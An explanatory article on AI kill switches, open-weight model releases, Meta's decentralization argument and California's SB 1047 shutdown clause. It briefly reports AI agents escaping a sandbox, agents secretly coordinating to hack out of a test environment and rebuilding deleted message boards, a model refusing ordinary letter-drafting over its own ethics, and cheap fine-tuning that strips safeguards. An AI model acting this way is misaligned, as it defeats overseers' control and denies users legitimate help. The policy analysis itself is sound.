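# The open-source and decentralization case against kill switches held by AI developers

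## What a developer can switch off, and what publishing the weights changes

A developer-held kill switch is a company's practical power to stop an AI model it made from running for all its users. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have this power over the models they sell, because those models run only on computers that the companies or their partners control. Other companies, including the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and, since December 2026, Amazon, publish some of their models as files that anyone can download, and they have no such power over the downloaded copies. People disagree sharply about which arrangement is safer. Much of the disagreement depends on what the switch can do and which of those abilities a company loses when it publishes a model.

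A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly, and they determine how the model turns a prompt into a reply. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and nobody can run it without both. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer and its hosting partners, and everyone else uses the model through an app or an online interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines the term in roughly this way.

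### One request to a closed model

Suppose a user in Lisbon asks a closed model to find the fault in a piece of code. Her laptop sends the question and an account identifier to a data centre that the developer runs or rents. The servers there check the account first, and the developer can refuse her if, for example, she has not paid or broke its rules last week. Filters may then scan the question and block it. If it gets through, the model generates a reply piece by piece. Its training may lead it to decline, and monitoring software can cut the reply off halfway. The user receives only text, and the weights never leave the data centre.

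Other firms often stand between the developer and the user. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes inference providers, which host and run models, from deployers, which offer models or applications built on them to the public. With a closed model, both need the developer's permission, so a developer that cuts off a deployer also cuts off all of that deployer's customers. Customisation also goes through the developer. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) describes how OpenAI let customers fine-tune its models (train them further on their own examples) only through OpenAI's interface, limited what the examples could contain, and stored the data on its own servers.

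The developer can also stop the whole model by taking its weights off the servers or by no longer passing requests to it. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer after a US export-control order (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Withdrawing a model after deployment is called a recall. To recall a closed model, the developer only has to use the kill switch and leave the model off.

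OpenAI has published a figure for how fast it can stop a model in its own research systems, but the figure does not cover ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from research to internal use to public release. The research stage relies on a central system called Control Room, which OpenAI's *Control Room* describes in more detail. The system connects every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. The output also stops if Control Room goes down.

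Those 35 seconds start once the decision is made, and making it can take much longer. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model acting through software tools, reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set out the company's procedure a month earlier. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up something worrying. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert was false, and if they could not, they were to pause the job. Under those targets, a job could run for an hour after the monitoring picked up a problem, even if the switch worked perfectly. The switch does eventually stop the job because OpenAI controls the machines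 it runs on, but it would have no effect on a computer that belonged to somebody else.

### One published model, step by step

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was a closed model for its first twelve days. Moonshot released it on its own online service on 23 October 2026 and promised the full weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). During those days Moonshot, like OpenAI, could refuse a request, close an account or take the model down. It then put the weights on Hugging Face, the main public repository for such files (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*).

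The upload alone is reversible. If nobody had downloaded the files, Moonshot could in principle have deleted them a minute later, and nothing would have changed.

**Download.** The first completed download ends that. Whoever has the files can run the model on their own servers with freely available software. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) names SGLang and vLLM as the most popular tools. The Lisbon user's question, which used to go to the developer's data centre, now stays on hardware that she or her employer controls. Moonshot has no account to close, and it cannot refuse a question it does not see. The only safeguards that come with the files are those trained into the weights, since the filters stay on Moonshot's servers. Some customers want this independence. When Amazon (2026) introduced its own open-weight model, Ergo, it said that customers wanted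 to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data.

Moonshot has as much control over its own service as before and could close it tomorrow, but other companies can now offer the same model. In July, Moonshot had stopped taking new subscribers for the earlier Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, pointed out that publishing the weights would let other organisations host the model themselves.

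**Mirror copies.** People who download a model can upload it elsewhere, creating a mirror. Özcan and colleagues write that published weights can spread this way "freely and indefinitely". While Hugging Face holds the only public copy, the developer can at least stop further downloads by removing it. Once mirrors exist, the developer can no longer recall the model this way, because people can still download it from the mirrors.

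**Compression.** A model's weights are usually first stored at 16 bits, or two bytes, each, so Ergo's 1.1 trillion weights take up about 2.2 terabytes. Storing each weight less precisely shrinks the file but lowers the model's quality somewhat. *Ergo*, an entry in the software directory TrustList, lists the model at 2.22 terabytes in 16-bit form, 1.17 terabytes in 8-bit form and 626 gigabytes in 4-bit form. Amazon published all three versions itself, but anyone with the largest could have made smaller ones. Compression weakens whatever protection the cost of hardware provided. It also makes copies harder to trace, since a search for files identical to the original will miss a compressed one.

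Hardware is still a barrier, though. Even 626 gigabytes is far beyond the memory of an ordinary computer, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts it in the "3T" class, meaning around three trillion weights. People with less equipment can run a smaller model, with weaker results. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by the organisation behind Firefox, the best model that fitted on one server in September scored ten points below the top score on a widely used index, and the best that fitted on a single graphics processor scored 23 below. Most users of the largest models will probably keep renting them from a hosting company.

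**Fine-tuning.** The developer's only remaining control over a downloaded copy is the safeguards trained into its weights, and further training can remove them. Nobel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a determined bad actor could remove such safeguards for less than $200, and mentioned "badLlama", a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama with none of the original's safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small, harmless-looking changes, which standard tests often failed to detect.

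Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't count on being able to fix the model's flaws. Others can fine-tune the weights and publish the result under another name. If Moonshot found a dangerous flaw in Kimi K3.1 Pro, it could publish corrected weights, but nobody would have to install them, and models derived from the old version could still have the flaw. The developer of a closed model can replace the weights on its own servers, and later requests then go to the new version.

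### Open-weight and open-source

Companies and journalists often call all such models "open source", but in software the term means more than a free download. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, requires among other things that a licence treat all users and uses alike, and that the source code be in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying it. Nobel and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 failed several of the definition's requirements. Its licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and banned certain uses. They thought Meta could fix these faults by editing the licence. The missing training data was more serious, because nobody can rebuild or fundamentally redesign a model from its weights alone.

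Llama was typical in this respect. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. A Swiss public consortium went further and released the data and training code along with the weights of a model it trained on public supercomputers.

The distinction makes little difference to the kill switch, since the weights are enough to run a model, copy it and strip its safeguards. It matters more for building later models. Nobel and colleagues argue that an engineer outside Meta who had Llama 2 could not have turned it into Llama 3, because fine-tuning only adjusts the existing model. So a download gives its owner lasting use of one model, but a better successor still has to come from somebody with the data and money to train it.

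### What remains after release

The developer can still decline to publish the next version. This is probably its strongest remaining power, because models age quickly and users will want a successor. A developer can also change what it publishes. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Özcan and colleagues explain that the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models steers open-weight developers towards safeguards before release and clear documentation, because monitoring misuse afterwards is so difficult. But safeguards built in before release have to anticipate the danger. If the developer learns of a new one a month after publication, it can use the lesson only in the next model.

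Licence terms also still apply after the weights are published, and a large company has legal and reputational reasons to respect them. They are much less effective against people the developer cannot identify or sue. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway. The licence gave Meta grounds to complain about such use, but no means of switching the models off.

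A developer can take its files down from a hosting site, or ask the site to remove a derivative that breaks the licence. This makes the model harder to find and may slow its spread, especially early on.

Governments can also act through the cloud companies that rent out computing power, because few people own machines that can run the largest models. US policymakers seriously considered this in 2026. Lawfare described talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions were "on the table". According to Tech Policy Press, officials objected to alleged distillation, the training of Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter against broad restrictions. By September, Mozilla was reporting that Washington had debated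 a ban and decided against it. A ban would have made it much harder for American businesses to rent a Chinese model from a domestic host, giving real control to the state and its courts rather than to the developer.

None of these measures recalls a copy that somebody already has. Ordinary downloaded weights are files on a disk that can be run without the developer's permission, even after the licence has ended or Hugging Face has removed them. A recall would require every holder to delete the files, including holders nobody can identify and those in countries where the order has no force.

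### Who publishes strong models in late 2026

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, the highest of any open-weight model, on an index that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used to compare models over time. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and Kimi was about three months behind the closed frontier. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, led the American open-weight models with 323. Amazon compared it with open-weight rivals including GLM 5.3, Inkling 2 Small, Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. Chinese models also lead in use, at least on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. Eight of its ten busiest models in August 2026, by volume of text, were open-weight, and Mozilla counted seven of those eight as Chinese-built.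 These figures leave out use on people's own machines, which no outside service can count.

### The dispute

Supporters of kill switches think a developer that publishes its weights gives up a safeguard it may badly need if the model turns out to be dangerous. Opponents think the developer is giving up control over everyone who depends on the model, and that no company, or government pressuring a company, should have that control.

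## Meta's case: safety through a balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, thinks the biggest danger from AI is that one company or government will have too much control over it. He explained why in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August 2026. Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* quoted him as more worried about centralization than about "any of the specific risks others are talking about".

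Zuckerberg writes mostly about who should have powerful AI and says little about who should be able to stop it. But his reasoning seems to apply to kill switches too, since a kill switch gives the developer power over users, who have no similar power over the developer.

### The argument in five steps

By "superintelligence" Zuckerberg means AI that is more capable than humans, and he expects people to be using it within a few years. His argument runs roughly as follows:

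1. People's values conflict. A single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone, however carefully its makers trained it.
2. People and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check, as they do in democratic government.
3. If a few people, companies or governments held superintelligence, or if an AI system held power itself, everyone else would be worse off.
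4. Superintelligence should therefore be spread widely, so that many people and businesses have agents that serve their own goals. It would help further if several leading labs had models with different values.
5. The most dangerous scenario is one in which leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves, even if they do so in the name of safety.

Zuckerberg first argues against what he calls the conventional view of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. On that view, developers who take enough time can produce a single benevolent superintelligence. He thinks an agent should share its user's goals instead of its maker's, within legal and safety limits. As an example of what goes wrong, he cites a leading model that refused to help draft a school's letter to prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical.

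It's hard to deny that values conflict. But the first step of Zuckerberg's argument isn't enough to support his conclusion, because a system can favour some values over others and still be something most people could live with. National constitutions do this. Many people who worry about AI also don't want a single superintelligence, even a benevolent one, and would prefer that nobody built one yet.

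The argument depends mostly on the second step. Competing interests often check each other in a democracy, but courts and police have authority over the competitors and are usually stronger than any of them. Zuckerberg accepts this. He writes that society must always give more power and resources to the defenders who keep bad actors in check, and he expects those defenders to have more computing power and sometimes better models. So he has an unequal balance in mind, in which safety comes partly from wide access and partly from some institutions having more power and resources than everyone else.

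### The lawyer and the cybersecurity system

Zuckerberg supports the argument with thought experiments. In one, a single person has a superintelligent lawyer, which gives them an unfair advantage in court even when their case is bad. He argues that if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford a much better lawyer than the other.

This assumes that everyone's lawyer would be about equally good. That is uncertain because Meta intends to offer free versions and auction extra computing power to people who want to pay for more. A large company could then buy far more legal work than a tenant suing it, though the gap might still be smaller than it is now if extra legal work stops helping much beyond some point. The example also assumes a court, where two lawyers can check each other because a judge decides the case, both sides have to obey, and the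 loser can usually appeal. Many of the dangers that worry safety researchers have no equivalent of a judge or an appeal.

The other main example is computer security. One person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, Zuckerberg argues, all systems would become more secure than they are today, because the same superintelligence would find and repair their weaknesses. His argument depends on defenders repairing flaws before attackers exploit them, and on owners installing the repairs, including a small hospital with old software and no security staff.

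Zuckerberg doesn't rely on this happening by itself in the near term. He proposes that labs share new models with the government during training so that engineers can strengthen critical systems early. That would give some defenders a head start rather than give everyone the same tool at the same time.

Both examples, and a similar one about business competition, compare a world in which one person has the technology with a world in which everybody has it. Neither world matches 2026, when several companies compete at the frontier and sell access to their models. The thought experiments don't help much with the practical choice of whether people should depend on those companies alone or also have strong models that no company can withdraw.

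### Meta's changing release policy

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", alongside a new set of Llama models that anyone could download. Time reported that he claimed open release would stop power from concentrating in a few companies. He also thought it would make AI safer, because outsiders could inspect the models and help correct accidental faults, and governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to police people who misused the same generation of models. Meta's practice has changed more than once since he first made this kind of argument.

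Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, made a related argument in posts and interviews in 2023 and 2024. He expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants. If a few companies on the American West Coast and in China controlled those assistants, he argued, they would control much of what people read and learn, which would be bad for democracy and cultural diversity. He wanted many assistants for the same reason people want a varied press, and saw open models as a foundation that others could use to build them.

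LeCun's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. It also doesn't require the best model to be open, since a newspaper, university or government could build its own assistant with a good enough open model. It supports publishing weights more clearly than Zuckerberg's argument does, because an assistant that only Meta can run would create the kind of dependence LeCun warned about.

By July 2025 Zuckerberg was more cautious. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, quoted a new text in which Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to take care over what it opened. Nolan recalls that Zuckerberg had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in capabilities might make open release unsafe. But in the letter he had presented openness mainly as a way to make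 AI safer, and now he was also presenting it as a possible source of danger.

Meta then built a new family of models, Muse, and at first kept it closed. In August 2026, outsiders could use Muse Spark only through Meta's developer interface, according to Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*.

Meta returned to open weights on the day of the essay, releasing Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with few restrictions. The model has 30 billion weights, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) described it as distilled from Muse. Raschka noted that Meta had not released an open-weight language model since Llama.

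Muse Glimmer is small enough to run on a personal computer, so the more important promise concerned Muse Spark 1.2. Axios reported on 10 August that Meta would open the weights of a version of it "in coming weeks". Meta kept the promise on 15 October, when its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion weights. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is Muse Spark 1.2. Meta said that it had given the model additional safety training because open weights raise their own considerations, and that the model met the company's thresholds for release. Meta's own licence covers the model and limits commercial use, so it is less permissive than Muse Glimmer's.

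By then Meta had newer models. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights. Three days before Muse Spark Open came out, Meta introduced its most capable models in *Muse Wonder* (2026), and customers could use them through its developer interface and its coding tool. Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had not said whether it would publish those weights either.

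So far, Meta seems to publish either a smaller relative of a closed model or a version it has already surpassed, though two releases are not much evidence of a policy.

### Hosted agents and published weights

"Spread widely" in the fourth step could mean that Meta gives billions of people an agent that runs on Meta's servers, or that it publishes weights that nobody can take back. Zuckerberg often moves between the two without saying which he means. Most of his concrete promises are about hosted services, including a personal agent that works around the clock and free versions for billions of people. He also strongly supports open source as a force against centralization, and opposes restrictions on foreign open models, as Meta and other companies did in their July letter. But on open models, he promises only that Meta will "resume releasing some open source models soon".

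Both kinds of access let more people use AI, but only published weights give them control over it. Suppose a billion people relied on Meta's hosted agents, and every agent faithfully served its user. Meta could still change or withdraw all of them within hours, and a government could order it to. The agents might help people limit the power of their landlords, employers and banks, but they would do little to limit Meta's. By Zuckerberg's own reasoning, this looks like a dangerous concentration of power.

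He does offer one safeguard, a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information or let anyone else see it. He compares this with the encryption on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. The mode would protect users against surveillance, including by governments, but not against losing the service, because a company can close an account it cannot read.

The fifth step is ambiguous in the same way. If keeping a powerful model means using it only inside the lab, then Meta avoids the worst case by selling access to Muse Wonder, and OpenAI and Anthropic avoid it with every model they sell. If it means keeping the weights, Meta was doing this with its best models in October 2026. The first reading fits the passage better, since Zuckerberg worries there about a superintelligence that no other system can check. But on that reading, his argument supports offering models to the public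 promptly and gives labs no particular reason to give up their kill switches.

Muse Spark Open comes closer to what an opponent of kill switches would want. Meta listed seven outside platforms that offered the model on the first day, so a customer who lost access to one could move to another. Meta also showed that the model runs on two high-end Apple desktops, with no outside service. Few households will buy two such machines, but a law firm or a local newspaper could. Meta has given up its kill switch for this model, although the model is no longer Meta's best.

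### The board as gatekeeper

Meta still decides which models to publish. Zuckerberg writes that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. Meta's independent directors will therefore have to approve the safety standards for new models, and will check each release against them. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Verdict reported that Meta had assessed Muse Glimmer for open-weight release under the framework.

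This could limit Zuckerberg if the directors are willing to refuse him. They may not be very independent in practice, since he controls most of the shareholder votes that elect them. The users whose power he wants to increase have no vote as users.

The arrangement also shows that Zuckerberg doesn't think wide distribution is enough to make every model safe. If he did, the board would have nothing to review. He and safety researchers both accept that a model could be too dangerous to publish, but they disagree about how dangerous it would have to be and who should decide. The board's approval matters most when Meta publishes weights, because that decision is hard to reverse.

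### Would many AI systems check one another?

Zuckerberg hopes that many agents with different owners will compete with and restrain one another, as people and businesses do in an economy. This could work in some cases. For example, a bank's agent could spot a fraudster's agent, or a tenant's agent could find an unfair clause that a landlord's agent put in a lease.

For this to work generally, agents have to be loyal to their users. Zuckerberg thinks the market will ensure this. People won't give sensitive tasks to an agent they distrust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising agents, developers must have solved alignment with individuals' interests. This inference seems hasty, because a user who would notice an agent booking the wrong flight is much less likely to notice one that rarely misbehaves or that conceals what it has done. People also use many products they only half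 trust.

The agents also need to differ from one another. A billion agents running on the same model would have the same flaws, and a trick that fooled one would probably fool the rest. Zuckerberg partly addresses this when he says several labs with different values would improve the balance. Published weights might help too, because other people can fine-tune them for their own purposes, though a fine-tuned model probably keeps many of the original's weaknesses.

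Agents could also cooperate with one another against the people who are supposed to control them. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column published in response to the essay, described a case from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards to coordinate hacking their way out of a test environment. When OpenAI found and deleted the boards, the agents recreated them. All these agents came from one company, so the incident is weak evidence about how a Meta agent and an Anthropic agent would behave towards each other. But it shows that having many agents doesn't guarantee they will act as rivals.

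Even agents that are loyal, varied and competitive might not protect outsiders. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent can stop each other from cheating while ignoring a neighbour whom the deal harms. The balance would also break down if one system got far enough ahead of the rest, a possibility Zuckerberg himself raises when discussing self-improving AI.

### Critics and Meta's replies

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that he pointed to at least three recent occasions on which AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies. He asked what made Meta think that it or anybody else could control something far more capable. He wants governments to pause advanced AI development.

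Zuckerberg shares some of this doubt. He sees no clear reason to expect benevolence from a superintelligence that people don't direct. He argues that people must therefore direct the great majority of AI towards their own goals, while labs watch self-improving systems closely and coordinate if they see signs of harmful behaviour. In a post on X on 15 September, Zuckerberg (2026) added that labs already have strong reasons to be careful, because customers won't want agents that don't do what they ask and labs face legal liability for harm. He said Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, and had not first asked other labs to do the same.

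These incentives probably help with faults that customers notice or that a court can trace to a developer, but they don't do much to address Aguirre's worry. If a system's own maker can't control it, giving it to more people won't make it controllable. Meta has a better reply to the pause he proposes. Zuckerberg warns that restricting capabilities leads towards centralization, especially if other countries are less restrictive. Enforcing a pause would itself require a good deal of central power.

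Andrea Miotti, the executive director of the campaign group Control AI, objected to the earlier letter in July 2024, but the objections also apply to much of the essay. Miotti told Time that an attacker needs to be lucky only once, whereas a defender has to be lucky every time. A virus can kill within days, while a treatment can take years to deploy.

The 2024 letter relied on institutions with more computing power to keep such attackers in check. In the essay, Zuckerberg adds that governments should control dangerous physical materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and should speed up the approval of treatments. He also observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, and says that developers should adjust their strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. That last assurance is much weaker for a model like Muse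 Spark Open, which Meta can't recall.

Zuckerberg also wrote that China would probably be able to steal the weights of closed models, since most technology companies could not protect them well enough. Miotti replied that Zuckerberg's solution was "to just give it to them for free". Zuckerberg's answer in the letter is that if China will get the models anyway, closing them mostly hurts startups, universities and small businesses. That is a reasonable point about a state with a capable intelligence service, but it doesn't apply to a criminal gang that could never have stolen the weights and can now download them.

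Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a colleague of Aguirre's, told Time that the most authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power, and that countries with few resources would suffer most from AI-powered attacks. A balance of power that favours the institutions with the most computing power is reassuring only if those institutions can be trusted.

A Platformer columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who has AI rather than whether anyone can control it. He says Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle a harm that society can't recover from by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic.

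Some of this is unfair. Zuckerberg calls keeping human control over AI the "ultimate question" about the balance of power, and he accepts that taking more time may be safer when American labs have a lead of more than a few months. Platformer also describes a world in which publishing weights quickly, for everyone, is the only safe strategy, but Zuckerberg promises to publish only some models, after a review. His replies on the pandemic are weak, though. He would change course after seeing harmful examples, and the first example might already be the catastrophe. This is a serious gap in the case for publishing the strongest models, because changing course is hardest with them.

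Platformer also notes that the essay's proposals suit Meta's business. Faster data-centre construction would help the company expand, looser rules on training data would help it in its copyright lawsuits, and legal protection for distillation would let it learn from its rivals' models. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that supports open-source AI, told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones. These interests may affect how long Meta keeps publishing its models, though they don't make Zuckerberg's argument wrong. Nolan quotes him as saying in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for companies that sell access to closed models. Meta now sells access to Muse Wonder, so publishing those weights could cost it more than publishing Llama did.

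## Andreessen Horowitz and Mozilla: against mandated shutdown and a few gatekeepers

Meta decides model by model whether to keep a kill switch. In 2024 California's legislature tried to make part of that decision by law, with a bill requiring developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) fought the bill, expecting it to harm startups and America's lead over China. Mozilla and writers who share its outlook had already made a different argument, that powerful technology is safer when the public can inspect it and no small group of companies controls access to it. In July 2026 a16z and Mozilla both signed a letter defending open-weight models.

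### California's shutdown clause

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It applied to "covered models", which at first meant models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and others of similar ability. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, unless it could show that the model would have no hazardous capabilities.

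The meaning of "full shutdown" changed at least three times. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it, defined the term as stopping the model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". The bill did not specify which person. If it meant the developer, the duty was easy to meet, but if it meant anyone, the developer of an open-weight model would have had to switch off copies on strangers' machines. No developer can do that with ordinary weights, so the only way to comply would have been to keep the weights private.

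MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that supporters of open models worried about this. In early June Wiener limited the duty to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster. He also exempted models offered under a licence available to everyone on the same terms, without negotiation. Open-weight models usually come with such a licence.

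The Assembly committee then rewrote the definition. Its analysis for a hearing on 18 June defined full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model", or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The new definition no longer included the licence exemption, and the phrase "controlled by a developer" now appeared only after derivatives. The European Audiovisual Observatory summarised the bill the same way. Andreessen Horowitz based its main objection to the kill switch on the position of that phrase.

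### The August letter

Fortune (2024) reported that the firm had already published an open letter in June warning that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development". On 1 July, Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that "kill switch" was an evocative but misleading phrase. He wrote that the shutdown duty applied only to models within the developer's control, that he had always intended this, and that a recent amendment had made it "crystal clear".

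Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered on 2 August in a letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. He argued that the limit Wiener described covered only derivatives, so developers would have to be able to shut down the covered model itself even if they didn't control it. He also argued that every model would need a switch in practice, because the duty began before training, when a developer can't know whether a model will be covered. He compared kill switches to backdoors in encryption, which hackers can exploit as easily as regulators can.

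The definition puts a condition on one item in a list but not on the item before it, which invites Ramaswamy's reading, and Wiener was wrong to call the wording crystal clear. But another part of the bill makes that reading much less plausible. The first item in the definition of a "covered model derivative" was an unmodified copy of a covered model. The bill would therefore have treated a downloaded copy of an open-weight model as a derivative, and the developer only had to be able to shut down derivatives it controlled. Elsewhere in his letter, Ramaswamy quoted the second item in that definition but not the first.

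His claim that every model would need a switch is weaker. By then, a covered model had to take more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing power to train. The developer estimated the cost itself at the start of training, and would generally know if it was about to spend that much.

The comparison with encryption would fit a switch built into the weights, because every copy would contain it and anyone who discovered how it worked could use it. For a hosted model, the switch is the developer's control over its own servers. A hacker who took over those servers could stop the model with or without the bill.

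Ramaswamy also argued that the bill would burden startups, partly because at least three existing models already exceeded a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. He misapplied this threshold, which concerned the computing power used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. He was counting the entire training of models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which were too small to be covered.

Ramaswamy also argued in the letter that the bill favoured closed models. The bill created an advisory committee that could issue guidelines only for open-source AI. He expected courts to use these guidelines as evidence of reasonable conduct, and so thought they could only add to the burdens on open developers. The one specific benefit he found was a possible tax credit, which the legislature would have had to pass separately. Wiener saw the committee as an advocate for open source, and pointed out that the board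 overseeing the new regulator would have a seat for the open-source community.

Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported a simpler objection from the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM. The alliance said the bill would penalise companies for opening up their models, although they have little or no control over what happens after somebody downloads one. This objection doesn't depend on how a shutdown is defined, and it is stronger than the firm's.

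### What the final bill required

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August. In the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the shutdown definition covered "a covered model controlled by a developer" and derivatives controlled by a developer, as Wiener had said he intended. A company that published its weights would have needed a way to stop its own hosted service, but not anyone else's copy. The claim that developers would need a kill switch for models outside their control is therefore false for the bill that passed, although the firm's complaint may have helped to get the wording fixed.

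The bill did make releasing weights harder in another way. Before offering a model to the public, a developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to assess the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

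A closed developer could meet these duties partly with safeguards on its own servers, while one that published weights could rely only on what it did before release. The law would therefore probably have required more before the release of an open-weight model than of an equally capable closed one, and it might have prevented some open-weight releases altogether. The AI Alliance saw this as a penalty on openness. Anyone who thinks an irreversible release is riskier would expect a safety law to treat it differently.

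The bill did limit the developer's responsibility for other people's actions. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to US House Democrats who had criticised the bill, also explained that responsibility for safety would pass to any other company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model.

Ramaswamy had also warned about court orders. The version of the bill he read let the attorney general seek the full shutdown or deletion of a model, so a startup could suddenly lose a model it depended on. The legislature removed that language but still allowed injunctions and any other relief a court considered appropriate. Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) gave the example of a court ordering a developer to reduce an unreasonable risk before continuing to distribute a model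 commercially. A court could probably still have taken a hosted model off the market temporarily. Under the final bill, developers also had to consider whether shutting down a model might disrupt critical infrastructure, so the drafters had at least thought about users who depend on a model.

He was right in August that officers would have to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but Wiener was also right that perjury requires a deliberate lie, not just a bad prediction. The final bill required only a signed statement and by then had no criminal violations, according to the Future of Life Institute.

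The only kill switch in the bill that could have reached a downloaded model was the cloud company's. The bill required the operator of a large computing cluster to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model. This would not have affected a law firm running an open-weight model in its own office, but it might have affected a company serving millions of people from a rented cluster. Wiener and Ramaswamy didn't discuss this provision in their exchange about the kill switch. It deserved more attention, because most users of the largest open-weight models rent their hardware or buy access from somebody who does.

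Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. The bill Newsom signed in 2025 did not include a shutdown duty.

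### Andreessen's case for competition

The firm's opposition to SB 1047 came from broader views that its co-founder Marc Andreessen had set out in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He expected enormous benefits from AI and thought it was a category error to fear that AI would decide to kill people, because he saw it as mathematics and code with no motives of its own. He was more worried that large AI companies would use such fears to win rules that kept out competitors. He compared this to US Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned sincerely against alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban.

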